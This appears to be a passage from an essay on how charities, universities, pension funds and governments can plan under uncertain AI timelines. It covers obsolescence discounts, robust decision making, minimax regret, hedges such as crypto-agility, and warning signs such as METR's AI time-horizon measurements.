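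The obsolescence discount accounts for the risk that a payment may never arrive or may no longer serve its purpose. It is separate from the interest rate, which reduces the present value of even a certain payment.

A planner can convert any forecast that gives a chance *p* of the change within *t* years into a yearly rate, *h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*t*). The table lists these rates for the forecasts above, counting *t* from the year each forecast was made.

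| Forecast | Event | Chance | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Machines could do every task better than people | 50% by 2047 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 40% by 2050 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI matters as much as agriculture, or more | 35% by 2040 | 3% |
| Ord, in Forethought | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038 | 6% |
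| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 31–60% |

An estimate of 10 percent a year is pessimistic compared with the large surveys, though Lifland and colleagues would presumably find it far too low. The rates also need adjusting for each plan. A scholarship that leads to entry-level office work could stop being useful years before AGI, while a fund that maintains a footpath could remain useful for some time after it.

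A constant rate is a simplification. Ord's figures imply a chance of about 3.5 percent a year for the next three years, about 6 percent a year from then until 2038, and less than 2 percent a year after that. This pattern makes sense because AI is improving quickly now, but if it hasn't transformed the world by 2038, some obstacle is probably slowing it down.

### A quick project and a slow one

Suppose a charity can afford only one of two projects. The quick one does 100 units of good a year for the next five years. The slow one does nothing for ten years, then 100 units a year for the following ten. The table gives the expected total for each.

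| Assumption | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| No obsolescence | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3% a year | 457 | 626 |
| 10% a year | 369 | 204 |
| 10% a year, with a 30% chance of no transition | 408 | 443 |
| Nothing counts after ten years | 500 | 0 |

At 10 percent a year, the quick project is much better, but a 30 percent chance that no transition comes makes the slow one better. The two are equal when that chance is about 25 percent. The charity's choice therefore depends as much on whether the transition happens as on when it happens, although public debate is mostly about the timing.

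The slow project is still worthwhile because it does twice as much good in total. To be worth the same, a benefit that arrives ten years later has to be 2.9 times as large at 10 percent a year, but only 1.4 times as large at 3 percent. Some slow projects easily pass that test because they grow. In 2009 Ord helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ord also argues that books are worth writing. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he estimates about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book would probably arrive early enough.

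### Levers that stop working

In 2025 the animal welfare charity Anima International asked Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West how the prospect of transformative AI should change animal advocates' work. Vaintrob and West mostly think about AI, and neither works on animal welfare. They spent about three days on their review and presented its conclusions as best guesses. Even so, it is one of the few attempts to assess which of a whole field's methods would survive the transition.

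Vaintrob and West expected little about the world to be the same by about 2035, though they allowed that AI progress might stall. They separated work that has its effects while the world is still fairly normal from work meant to have effects afterwards. Most of the methods that advocates use now, such as corporate pledges, depend on today's companies and farms and might not work after the transition.

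Anima International's Polish branch had already estimated that such pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West drew an alternative curve that allowed for AI, and the median fell to 9. If the yearly chance of a pledge losing its relevance were constant, it would be 1.9 percent under the original estimate and 7.4 percent under the new one. With the new estimate, a pledge that helped the same number of hens each year would do about a quarter as much good in total. Vaintrob and West call their curve oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it, but it shows how a yearly risk that seems small can greatly reduce the value of a plan whose benefits are spread over decades.

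They mainly advise discounting heavily, and counting effects after the transition as roughly zero unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. They suggest that ignoring everything more than ten years away might be a workable, though very crude, version of this rule. It would rule out the egg campaign, whose benefits begin in 2041.

The advice favours quick work. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, an essay that quotes the review with approval, warns that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, so advocates can't assume that their usual work is quick enough. Its example of faster work is the Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps producers slaughter shrimp more humanely and says its stunning machines are usually running six to eight months after a producer signs up. Even quick work can look poor if the planner's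 time limit is strict enough. If finding the producer takes a year and a machine makes a difference for ten years, a planner who ignores everything after ten years still counts 84 percent of the benefit, but one who ignores everything after five years counts only 34 percent.

Vaintrob and West also recommend using AI to improve ordinary advocacy, raising money from people who have invested in AI, and building skills and reserves that advocates could use in many futures. They advise against campaigning to restrict AI-controlled livestock farming, because new rules would take years to pass and might soon be irrelevant. They think advocates who care about the distant future should stop concentrating on farm animals, because they expect some new technology to replace them, as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. People might keep wild animals out of affection for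 nature, so most of the remaining animal suffering could be in the wild.

### Testing the advice on cage-free pledges

The rule discounts a plan's benefits for the chance of a transition, which is sound if the forecasts are roughly right. It also sets the benefit after a transition to zero. This is a stronger claim, and one reader of the review challenged it with six scenarios for a McDonald's cage-free pledge in 2050.

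In one scenario, no physical humans are left. In another, people eat food, such as meat grown from cells, that makes the pledge irrelevant. In a third, people still eat much as they do now but no longer want McDonald's. In a fourth, the world changes radically but McDonald's survives. In a fifth, AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, and in a sixth, nobody develops AGI. The reader thought the last three too likely to ignore.

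Vaintrob and West could accept most of this. If AI resembles the internet or AGI never arrives, there is no transition, and the pledge counts in full under their rule. The main disagreement is about a world that changes radically but still has a McDonald's. West replied that a rise of about 40 percent in egg prices is already enough for companies to feel justified in dropping their pledges, and that the collapse of the old economic order would be a much better excuse. A McDonald's that ran without human workers would also probably find something more profitable than battery cages, and possibly even crueller.

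Other readers replied that tastes change slowly. Ten years after a transition, most of the same people would be alive, and many would still want the food they grew up with. This is a good reason to expect continued demand for eggs, but a weaker reason to expect the pledge to keep mattering. If people became very rich, they might hardly notice the extra cost of cage-free eggs, and farms might give up cages without any campaign. The hens would be better off, but not because of the charity. A planner can count a benefit after the transition only if the pledge survives and achieves something that would not have happened anyway.

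The advice is nearly right in this case. If the pledge has a 10 percent chance of surviving a transition and, if it survives, a 50 percent chance of mattering, its expected benefit in each year after the transition is 5 percent of the benefit in a normal year. Using 5 percent instead of zero would seldom change a planner's choice, unless the benefits could last for a very long time.

### When the stakes are very large

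That exception is the basis of the main argument against the rule. The world after the transition could contain far more people and animals than today's and last for millions of years. Even a tiny chance of improving it might then be worth more than a reliable improvement now.

Vaintrob and West answer that an effect on such an unfamiliar world could as easily be bad as good. If an action has a chance *p* of doing an amount of good *V* and a chance *n* of doing the same amount of harm, its expected value is (*p* − *n*)*V*. For example, a campaign with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sparing a trillion animals would spare a billion on average, far more than most campaigns could achieve. But if it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming a trillion, its expected value is zero.

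Efforts to help animals could plausibly end up harming them. An AI trained to care about farm animals might keep farms going in an improved form when they would otherwise have disappeared. West points to the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, under which no being should have its genetic structure modified in ways that threaten its healthy functioning. If this rule became permanent law, it might stop anyone from breeding animals that feel less pain, even though it sounds kind to animals.

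The answer does not completely defeat the argument, because the total is near zero only if the two chances are almost exactly equal. If the chance of harm were 0.9 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the campaign would still be worth 100 million animals. But nobody can estimate either chance that precisely, and a small error would change whether the campaign is expected to help or harm. So the rule is best understood as requiring anyone who counts enormous benefits to first give evidence for why the action would push the future in one direction and not the other.

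### What might last

Vaintrob and West think the best candidates are decisions made at turning points, when several outcomes are possible and whichever one occurs is hard to reverse. For example, the US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products on instructions from Congress. If a future government used AI to enforce such rules, it might keep paying for meat that nobody wanted to eat. An international agreement that historical practices must be allowed to continue could have a similar effect. Preventing such rules could do good long after the transition, because value lock-in would otherwise preserve them. Decisions about taking animals to other planets might also last. But Vaintrob and West found no specific opportunity ready for funding, although they spent little time looking.

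Changing how companies train AI seems less reliable to them. A commitment to give weight to all sentient beings might carry over from one model to the next, especially if it costs the company little. But developers might replace today's training methods, and competition could reward AI systems that ignore animals, whatever their developers intended.

History gives some guidance on which rules survive an upheaval. The American constitution of 1787 gave every state an equal vote in the Senate. The country was then mostly agricultural, but the rule still holds, partly because no state can lose its equal vote without its own consent. An English law of 1563 required long apprenticeships in many trades, but factory owners had little use for that requirement, and Parliament repealed it in 1814. After industrialisation, the Senate rule still had powerful defenders, and its terms still meant something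 because there were still states and votes. A planner can ask whether a promise that is supposed to outlast the transition will still have powerful defenders and whether its terms will still mean something. The egg pledge does badly on both counts, because hens have no power and people may no longer keep them in cages.

A change in values might have a lasting effect even without a law. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* argues in a footnote that ending factory farming before the transition could matter far more than reducing suffering over the next few years. If so, advocates who switched to quick improvements could make the long-term outcome worse. The argument holds only if advocates can end factory farming in time, which looks unlikely on short timelines, and the change in values persists afterwards. Both are possible, but a planner who relies on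 them should estimate the probability of each.

### Is there a middle ground?

Some critics, who endorse several of Vaintrob and West's recommendations, think many other animal advocates underestimate how strange the future could be. They argue that only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows or stops and ordinary advocacy continues, or superhuman AI transforms everything, in which case neither factory farming nor today's politics could survive. These critics object to advocates who expect AI to make meat grown from cells cheap but still worry that farm lobbyists will get it banned. The critics think AI capable of solving the technical problem would also upend the politics.

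To illustrate the speed, they imagine living in England from 1520 to 2020 with those five centuries compressed into five years. Someone who spent the third year planning for the wool trade would have been foolish. The comparison is useful, but it assumes that AI would speed up building, lawmaking and persuasion as much as it speeds up thought, which Kapoor and colleagues deny.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered a middle ground plausible. Experts and superforecasters both thought the most likely outcome by 2040 was AI with an impact on a par with electricity's, at about 35 percent. In that world, AI could make cell-grown meat much cheaper while governments still argued over whether to allow it. Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities before, so the figure may be too high, but it would have to be far too high before a planner could ignore this outcome. The critics'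 argument is stronger as a test of consistency. A plan should not assume both AI that can do almost anything and an unchanged legal system.

### Futures in which humanity does not survive

In Grace and colleagues' survey, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In such a future nobody would pay pensions or keep pledges, so the obsolescence rate should include that chance.

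The risk of extinction is a weaker reason to ignore the period after the transition than it may seem. If the transition has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, benefits that would otherwise outlast it lose a tenth of their expected value. Even at 50 percent, the figure one reader of Vaintrob and West's review gave, they lose half. Their expected value falls far more because a pledge or a law might no longer mean anything to the survivors.

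Work to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone stands out because, if it succeeds, its effects last beyond the transition without depending on any company, law or fashion. Vaintrob and West suspect that some work of this general kind may do more for animals in the long run than any of the animal projects they considered. Whether it would help animals depends on how the people it saved treat them.

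## Choosing actions that hold up if the assumptions fail

Forecasts of when the transition will happen differ by decades, so most planners will have to commit money before they know which of their assumptions will hold. They can still look for actions that do reasonably well whether or not those assumptions hold.

### Shaping and hedging actions

Shaping actions change the chance that an assumption will fail, while hedging actions help the planner cope if it does. Dewar and colleagues illustrate hedging with a picnic. The hosts can't stop the rain, but they can clear a space indoors and move the barbecue under the eaves. They have to do both before it rains, but they can wait until the rain starts to carry the table inside.

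The egg charity could take a shaping action by getting the supermarket chains to write the pledge into long contracts with their suppliers, which would make the pledge harder for a new owner to drop. As a hedge, it could keep two staff members who know how to campaign for a law, in case the chains drop the pledge anyway.

Hedging takes more work because planners have to imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there. At one workshop, US Army planners imagined a world in which the United Nations had taken over peacekeeping and rarely called on American soldiers. They redesigned the Army as a small combat force with a large reserve for training and help at home. They then decided they preferred this world to the one they had been planning for, and listed actions that might bring it about. Shaping actions can therefore also make an assumption more likely to fail.

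Few organisations can do everything on their list at once. Dewar and colleagues advise acting now if a warning is unlikely to come early enough and the action would take too long once the assumption had failed. Suppose the university's trustees would need two years to get a court's approval for new purposes, and the market for graduates could collapse in one. They should apply now for wider powers. If they only need to move money from one account to another, they can wait.

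Hedging can also undermine shaping. Someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Similarly, if the egg charity publicly prepared for chains to break their pledges, the chains might conclude that they could get away with it.

### Robust decision making

Planners usually agree on a forecast and then choose the best plan for it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes how this can go wrong when the future is very uncertain. Planners may never reach a decision because they can't agree on the forecast, or they may agree, become overconfident, and choose a plan that fails when events turn out differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that planners spend less time debating exact probabilities and more time preparing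 for plausible scenarios that would cause them serious trouble.

*Robust decision making*, a method developed at RAND, starts with a plan instead of a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to using models to describe a single best-estimate future. Analysts test a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and mark every run where the plan falls below a minimum standard. They then look for the conditions the failures have in common, change the plan to do better under those conditions, and test it again.

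In the earlier example, a charity chooses between a quick project and a slow one that does twice as much good, but only after ten years. The charity doesn't know the yearly chance that the transition will make its work obsolete, or the chance that no transition will ever come. Trying every combination of the two shows that the quick project can be the better choice only if the yearly chance is above about 5.5 percent and the chance of no transition is below about 32 percent. Staff who disagree about both figures may still agree on whether both conditions hold.

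They could also improve the slow project. If its benefits started after five years instead of ten, it could lose only if the yearly chance was above about 9 percent and the chance of no transition was below about 24 percent. The plan would then fail in fewer possible futures, even with forecasts that were no more accurate.

The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to seven American states. People disagreed about future climate and water demand. Using the method, the Bureau could set those disputes aside and study which combinations of low flow and long drought would empty the reservoirs.

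Robust decision making suits planners who have a model, some time and a plan they can still change. Its critics object that the results depend on choices that look technical, such as what counts as failure and which runs to include. If analysts report that a plan fails in 20 percent of runs, readers will tend to take that as a 20 percent chance of failure, when it may only mean that the analysts included many runs with explosive growth.

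The method also shares a weakness with sensitivity analysis, since a thousand runs of one model all use the same equations. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing climate policies across 100 model structures, but these all came from published research, so they could still share a mistake.

### Minimax regret

A planner with only a few options and scenarios can use a simpler rule called *minimax regret*, which the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. An option's *regret* in a scenario is how much less it yields than the best option for that scenario. The planner finds each option's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the option for which it is smallest.

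The figures in this example are invented. An organisation is choosing between a plan that assumes the world will stay much as it is, a plan that assumes AI will transform it, and a staged plan that starts with modest commitments and adds to them later. The scenarios are slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI.

| Plan | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 100 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
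| Transformation | 30 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Staged | 80 | 75 | 65 | 25 |

The best available results are 100 in the slow scenario, 75 in the moderate one and 90 in the rapid one. The continuity plan falls short of these by 0, 5 and 80, so its largest regret is 80. The staged plan falls short by 20, 0 and 25. It is the best plan only in the moderate scenario, but its largest regret is 25.

Someone who trusts the probabilities would compare expected values instead. Suppose the moderate scenario has a probability of 0.36 and the rapid one has a probability of *r*, leaving 0.64 − *r* for the slow one. The expected value is then 89.2 − 90*r* for the continuity plan, 78.2 − 15*r* for the staged plan, and 40.8 + 60*r* for the transformation plan. The continuity plan is best when *r* is below about 0.15, the staged plan when *r* is between about 0.15 and 0.50, and the transformation plan when *r* is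 higher.

Economists surveyed in late 2025 and early 2026 gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, just below the first threshold. At 14 percent, the continuity plan scores half a point higher than the staged plan, 76.6 to 76.1. But that comparison gives the moderate scenario a 36 percent chance, and the economists gave it 47 percent. With all three of their figures, the staged plan scores about two points higher, 75.6 to 73.3. No survey is precise enough to show which plan is better when the scores are this close. By choosing the staged plan, the organisation would give up very little on average and would avoid a disaster in the rapid scenario, where that plan scores 55 points higher.

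Minimax regret can also favour bolder action. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, the rule favours faster cuts in emissions.

### Objections to minimax regret

The most obvious objection is that the rule ignores probability. If the slow scenario had a 99.9 percent chance and the rapid one 0.1 percent, the rule would still select the staged plan, even though that plan would score about 20 points lower on average. The rule therefore makes sense only if everyone accepts that each scenario is a serious possibility.

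The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes a gamble that yields 180 in the rapid scenario and nothing in the others. The best rapid result is now 180 instead of 90, so the staged plan's largest regret rises from 25 to 115. The largest regret is 100 for the gamble and 90 for the transformation plan, so the rule now selects the transformation plan, even though the only change was adding a gamble that is itself rejected. Planners should therefore agree on a list of realistic options before they calculate any regrets.

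Under another rule, max-min, the planner chooses the option whose worst result is best. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods used in climate economics, calls it "often too conservative". If the organisation could leave its money in a bank and get 66 in every scenario, max-min would favour the bank over the staged plan, whose worst result is 65. Compared with the staged plan, the bank would give the organisation one point more in the rapid scenario and 14 fewer in the slow one. Minimax regret would still favour the staged plan. The review also concludes that none of these methods gives a unique answer.

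Minimax regret suits a large, one-off decision that a board has to make and explain. Expected value is better for choices that an organisation repeats often, such as small grants, because losses and gains will roughly average out. If the rules disagree, the planner should find out which scenario causes the disagreement and look at it more closely.

### What hedges cost

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments judge a possible preparation by whether it would be valuable in many possible futures and whether it offers cheap protection against the most severe ones. Other planners can use the same tests, but they also need to know what they would lose by making each hedge if the assumption holds.

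The simplest hedge is to deliver benefits sooner. Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation created by the American businessman Chuck Feeney, committed the last of its roughly $8 billion in 2016 and closed in 2020. Feeney wanted to see the money do good in his lifetime, but a foundation could also spend early because it is worried about AI. Spending everything early leaves nothing for later needs, so Atlantic could make no new commitments when the pandemic arrived. With an obsolescence discount of 10 percent a year, a benefit that arrives five years sooner can be 41 percent smaller and still be worth as much.

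Other planners keep money and staff uncommitted. When oil was expensive, many oil companies paid premiums to buy rivals for their oil fields. Shell's planners had worked through a scenario in which prices collapsed, and the company refused to pay such premiums. Dewar and colleagues report that when prices did collapse, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell. A company that held back while prices kept rising would not have become a famous example. Keeping money uncommitted also reduces income. If the university moved $100 million of its endowment from investments earning 4.5 percent into deposits earning 1 percent, it would lose $3.5 million a year, about 8 percent of what it spends. Uncommitted staff are harder to keep than money, because good people leave if they have too little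 to do.

Some rules adjust automatically, such as Denmark's, which links the state pension age to life expectancy. In 2025 the Danish parliament voted to raise that age to 70, starting in 2040. The link protects the budget if people live longer, but it is hard on people whose health fails before they reach the new age. In Sweden, state pensions follow wages, and an automatic brake slows their growth or cuts them if the scheme's obligations exceed its assets. Before the brake first took effect in 2010, parliament softened the formula to spread the cuts over several years. Even an automatic rule therefore works as designed only if politicians don't change it.

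An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's emergency coronavirus law lapsed after two years, as Parliament had intended. Renewing laws takes up legislators' time, though, and businesses are reluctant to invest under rules that may disappear. Expiry dates also remove protections. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons, and the ban ended ten years later because Congress did not renew it. If AI weakens citizens' influence over governments, citizens may be unable to win back a right that has expired. An expiry date therefore makes more sense for a new government power than for a safeguard against one.

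A planner can also spread effort over short and long timelines, as investors do when they buy bonds that fall due in different years. Suppose the charity with the two projects considers only two possibilities, that no transition comes or that nothing counts after ten years. The quick project does 500 units of good in both cases, while the slow one does 1,000 in the first and none in the second. Choosing either project risks a regret of 500, while dividing the money equally reduces the largest regret to 250. However, a split has a higher expected value than the better project only if the first dollars spent on each do more good than later ones. Many projects also need a minimum amount of money to work, which a split may not provide.

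Finally, a planner who would suffer if AI did most work can own assets that would gain value in that case. Norway's government fund, which invests the country's oil money abroad, holds about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, so it profits when listed AI companies do. The university could try something similar. Suppose it receives $9 million a year in gifts and would lose all of it if graduates' salaries collapsed. If AI shares tripled in that event, the university would need to hold $100 million of them today to replace the gifts, by spending 4.5 percent of the $200 million gain each year. If the shares halved instead, it would lose $50 million and have $2.25 million less to spend each year.

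### Hedges that fail along with the plan

The university's shares protect it only if courts still enforce property rights and governments let shareholders keep most of the profits. If graduates can't find work, voters may demand a large share of those profits. If a new tax took half of the gain, the hedge would replace only half of the lost gifts. The profits might also go to a private company or a foreign state that the university can't invest in.

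Wage-linked pensions have a similar problem. If wages fall by 20 percent and pensions fall with them, the contribution rate stays the same and the scheme remains solvent. But if wages fell because AI had moved income to owners of capital, pensioners would get poorer while the country got richer. Linking pensions to wages protects the scheme against slow growth, but it assumes that growth and wages move together.

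Some people hold bitcoin in case banks or governments fail them, but its security depends on a mathematical problem staying hard to solve. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most cryptocurrency wallets rely on elliptic curves, a branch of mathematics used in encryption. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to find most uses of elliptic curves. Bitcoin was at a two-year low that week, though its price could have fallen for other reasons.

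The table lists an assumption behind each kind of hedge.

| Hedge | What it still takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Bringing benefits forward | Money can do nearly as much good now as later |
| Keeping money and staff uncommitted | There will be time to use them, and money will still buy what the planner needs |
| Rules that adjust themselves | The index, such as average wages, still reflects what the country can afford |
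| Expiry dates on laws | A legislature that answers to citizens will decide what comes next |
| Spreading effort over timelines | Each project still works with less money |
| Assets that gain if AI does | Owners keep their property, and the profits reach companies they can invest in |

Every hedge depends on assumptions, which planners can identify by asking why the hedge should work. They can then avoid relying on several hedges that would all fail for the same reason, as shares, bonds and bank deposits would if property rights collapsed.

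### Encryption that can be replaced

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve, and the advice about which problems to use keeps changing. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recounts that in 2005 the NSA urged people to switch to elliptic curves from RSA, a method developed in 1978. Ten years later it told those who hadn't switched to save their money and prepare for "post-quantum" methods, which should resist future quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, released the first of these in 2024. The advice could change several times during the life of a device built to last twenty years.

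In late 2026 AI gave planners two new reasons to worry. On 30 November Anthropic published results its AI had found about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. A panel of cryptographers assessed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum attack, which shows that scaling up the standards in a certain way would increase security much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The attack is impractical, since it would need far more than 2^1000 operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The panel expects it to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten real systems.

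Two days later, American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them about other discoveries, which affect encryption already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not say which encryption methods were affected.

Specialists disagreed about what the agencies knew. The NSA published a list of methods that it wanted operators to find, and Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from it that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the NSA had already recommended the methods it still allows. Yet both recommend moving quickly to the post-quantum standards. This is a robust choice because, as Hurst points out, nobody has to settle the dispute first.

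The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which wrote the assessment of the lattice results, also recommends continuing the move. It advises designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace one encryption method with another, a property called *crypto-agility*. It also encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. The group wants standards bodies to approve more kinds of methods, even if some are less efficient.

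NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it told organisations to speed up their transition, starting with the systems that matter most. Its guide, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), had come out only six weeks earlier, in October. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST now plans to retire the older methods sooner. An organisation that had built its systems around the dates in the October guide would have to replan, while one that could change methods at any time would mostly need to change its schedule.

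The operator of an up-to-date web server can often turn on post-quantum encryption in its settings, while the owner of a device whose encryption method is fixed in its hardware may have to replace the circuit board. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. This is good evidence that agility makes it easier to respond, but not yet that it prevents damage, because nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical attack based on the new findings.

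Agility costs money before anyone needs it, because organisations have to find out where they use encryption, buy equipment that can change methods, and practise the change. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes a security executive who expects this to be hardest for operators of critical infrastructure and others short of money and staff. Mengesha argues that AI companies underinvest in robustness because they pay the whole cost while the benefits are spread over everyone a failure would have harmed, and the same may be true of equipment makers. But Soghoian warns that a rushed change costs far more than a planned one and can take important systems offline.

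Being able to replace a method is of little use if nobody replaces it, and even a planned change can take a very long time. American federal agencies had until December 2009 to start signing their internet address records, a protection against forged websites. Hurst notes that almost seventeen years later, NIST's scans still find federal sites without it.

Agility also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. Spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it decades later, once they can break the encryption. SMBlog recommends considering how long a secret matters. The NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, but few people will still care by then what they bought online. For secrets that must last, owners need stronger encryption before they send the message, and a hybrid is the better hedge.

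Cryptographic hybrids depend on their parts failing separately, and AI that gets better at mathematics in general could threaten all the parts. A common hybrid on the web combines a 256-bit elliptic curve with a lattice method, and bad news about both kinds of mathematics arrived within three days. The hybrid still protects its users because the lattice result is harmless in practice, but the two risks are clearly not independent.

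Replacement can even depend on the method that has failed. A device checks an update's digital signature before installing it, and that signature relies on encryption mathematics too. Hurst warns that an attacker who could forge signatures could sign a software update. The attacker could then take over the device through the same update system that was supposed to deliver the repair. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by requiring a second signature based on different mathematics, but they have to build that requirement into devices before the first signature method fails.

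## Choosing warning signs and deciding when to revise the plan

Most hedges work only if planners start them before the assumption fails. Signposts are signs that an assumption is failing or about to fail. Planners who choose them in advance are more likely to act in time.

### What makes a good signpost

A good warning sign tests one assumption. To test whether a degree still leads to better-paid work, for example, the university's trustees could track the pay gap between graduates and non-graduates under 30. "Rapid progress in AI" is too broad a sign, because they will see it without learning which part of their spending rule to change.

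Planners must also be able to observe the signpost regularly. For example, the share of an AI company's research that AI does would be very informative, but companies don't publish it.

A warning sign also has to come early. The pay gap narrows only after graduates start work on lower salaries, and by then the university has awarded several more years of scholarships. Entry-level vacancies would probably fall sooner. This is why Dewar and colleagues consider signposts together with *warning time*, the period between the sign and the failure of the assumption.

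### How much warning a pension fund needs

The warning is long enough only if

*W > D + R + C + A*

where *W* is the warning time, *D* is the delay before the data reach the planner, *R* is the wait until somebody reviews them, *C* is the time it takes to decide and *A* is the time it takes to act.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a pension fund reviews its assumptions every three years, a common interval in Britain. Contributions are a percentage of members' pay, so the fund's plan relies on the assumption that total pay will keep up with inflation. Its warning sign is a drop in the number of young people its employers hire, which the trustees expect about three years before total pay starts to fall.

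| Step | Present timetable | With quarterly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Data reach the fund | 6 months | 3 months |
| Wait for a review | up to 36 months | up to 3 months |
| Trustees decide | 12 months | 6 months |
| New contributions or investments take effect | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | up to 66 months | up to 24 months |

On the present timetable, the fund could take five and a half years to respond to a three-year warning. It would respond in time only if the data arrived in the last six months before a review, a 1 in 6 chance. With quarterly checks, it would always have at least a year to spare. The trustees could still hold a full review every three years, as long as someone checked the hiring figures each quarter and could call an early review.

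### Signs of capability, adoption and outcome

Capability signs show what AI can do, adoption signs show how much people use it, and outcome signs show what has happened to jobs, pay and output. They usually appear in that order.

| Kind of sign | Example | Assumptions it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI finishes longer software projects unaided | Encryption stays secure; a good paper shows that its author is able |
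| Adoption | More firms give AI the work of junior staff | Graduates find entry-level jobs; institutions still need people |
| Outcome | Total pay grows more slowly than output | Payroll taxes and pension contributions keep up with promises |

A mathematics department that waited for employment figures before it stopped judging candidates only by their published papers would have reacted far too late. Pension contributions are also a late sign, because they fall only when pay falls. But a pension fund that cut its forecast of members' pay whenever an AI model passed a new test would have cut it several times since 2023 without good reason.

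RAND's 2026 report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives governments similar advice. Security measures should respond to capabilities AI has demonstrated, even before they appear in commercial products. Governments should keep supporting research regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive. Help for workers can wait until AI has measurable effects on jobs and wages, but programs such as retraining and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to build them beforehand.

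### RAND's two triggers

RAND's report also recommends concrete triggers for reassessing a plan. For example, planners who expect advanced AI to be a long way off should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The first trigger is close. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach two weeks in March 2027 and four weeks by the end of June. A fund that checked only every three years would miss ten doublings, which would take the length from one week to about twenty years.

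These figures come from METR, which times people on a set of tasks and then estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's "time horizon", is easy to misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time hardly changes with the method, but that a plausible error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present pace, such an error would shift the date AI crosses a threshold by only about four months.

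A bigger problem is that a computer can check the answers to most of the tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Someone running a software project for several weeks also has to decide what is worth building, so AI could pass the trigger on METR's scale and still be unable to run many real projects.

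It is harder to tell whether the second trigger has been met, because RAND's wording is unclear about what counts as "half of AI research." AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, but people still choose most of the research directions. RAND's report recommends that companies measure the automation themselves, and warns that they may be reluctant to share the results with competitors and regulators.

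### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

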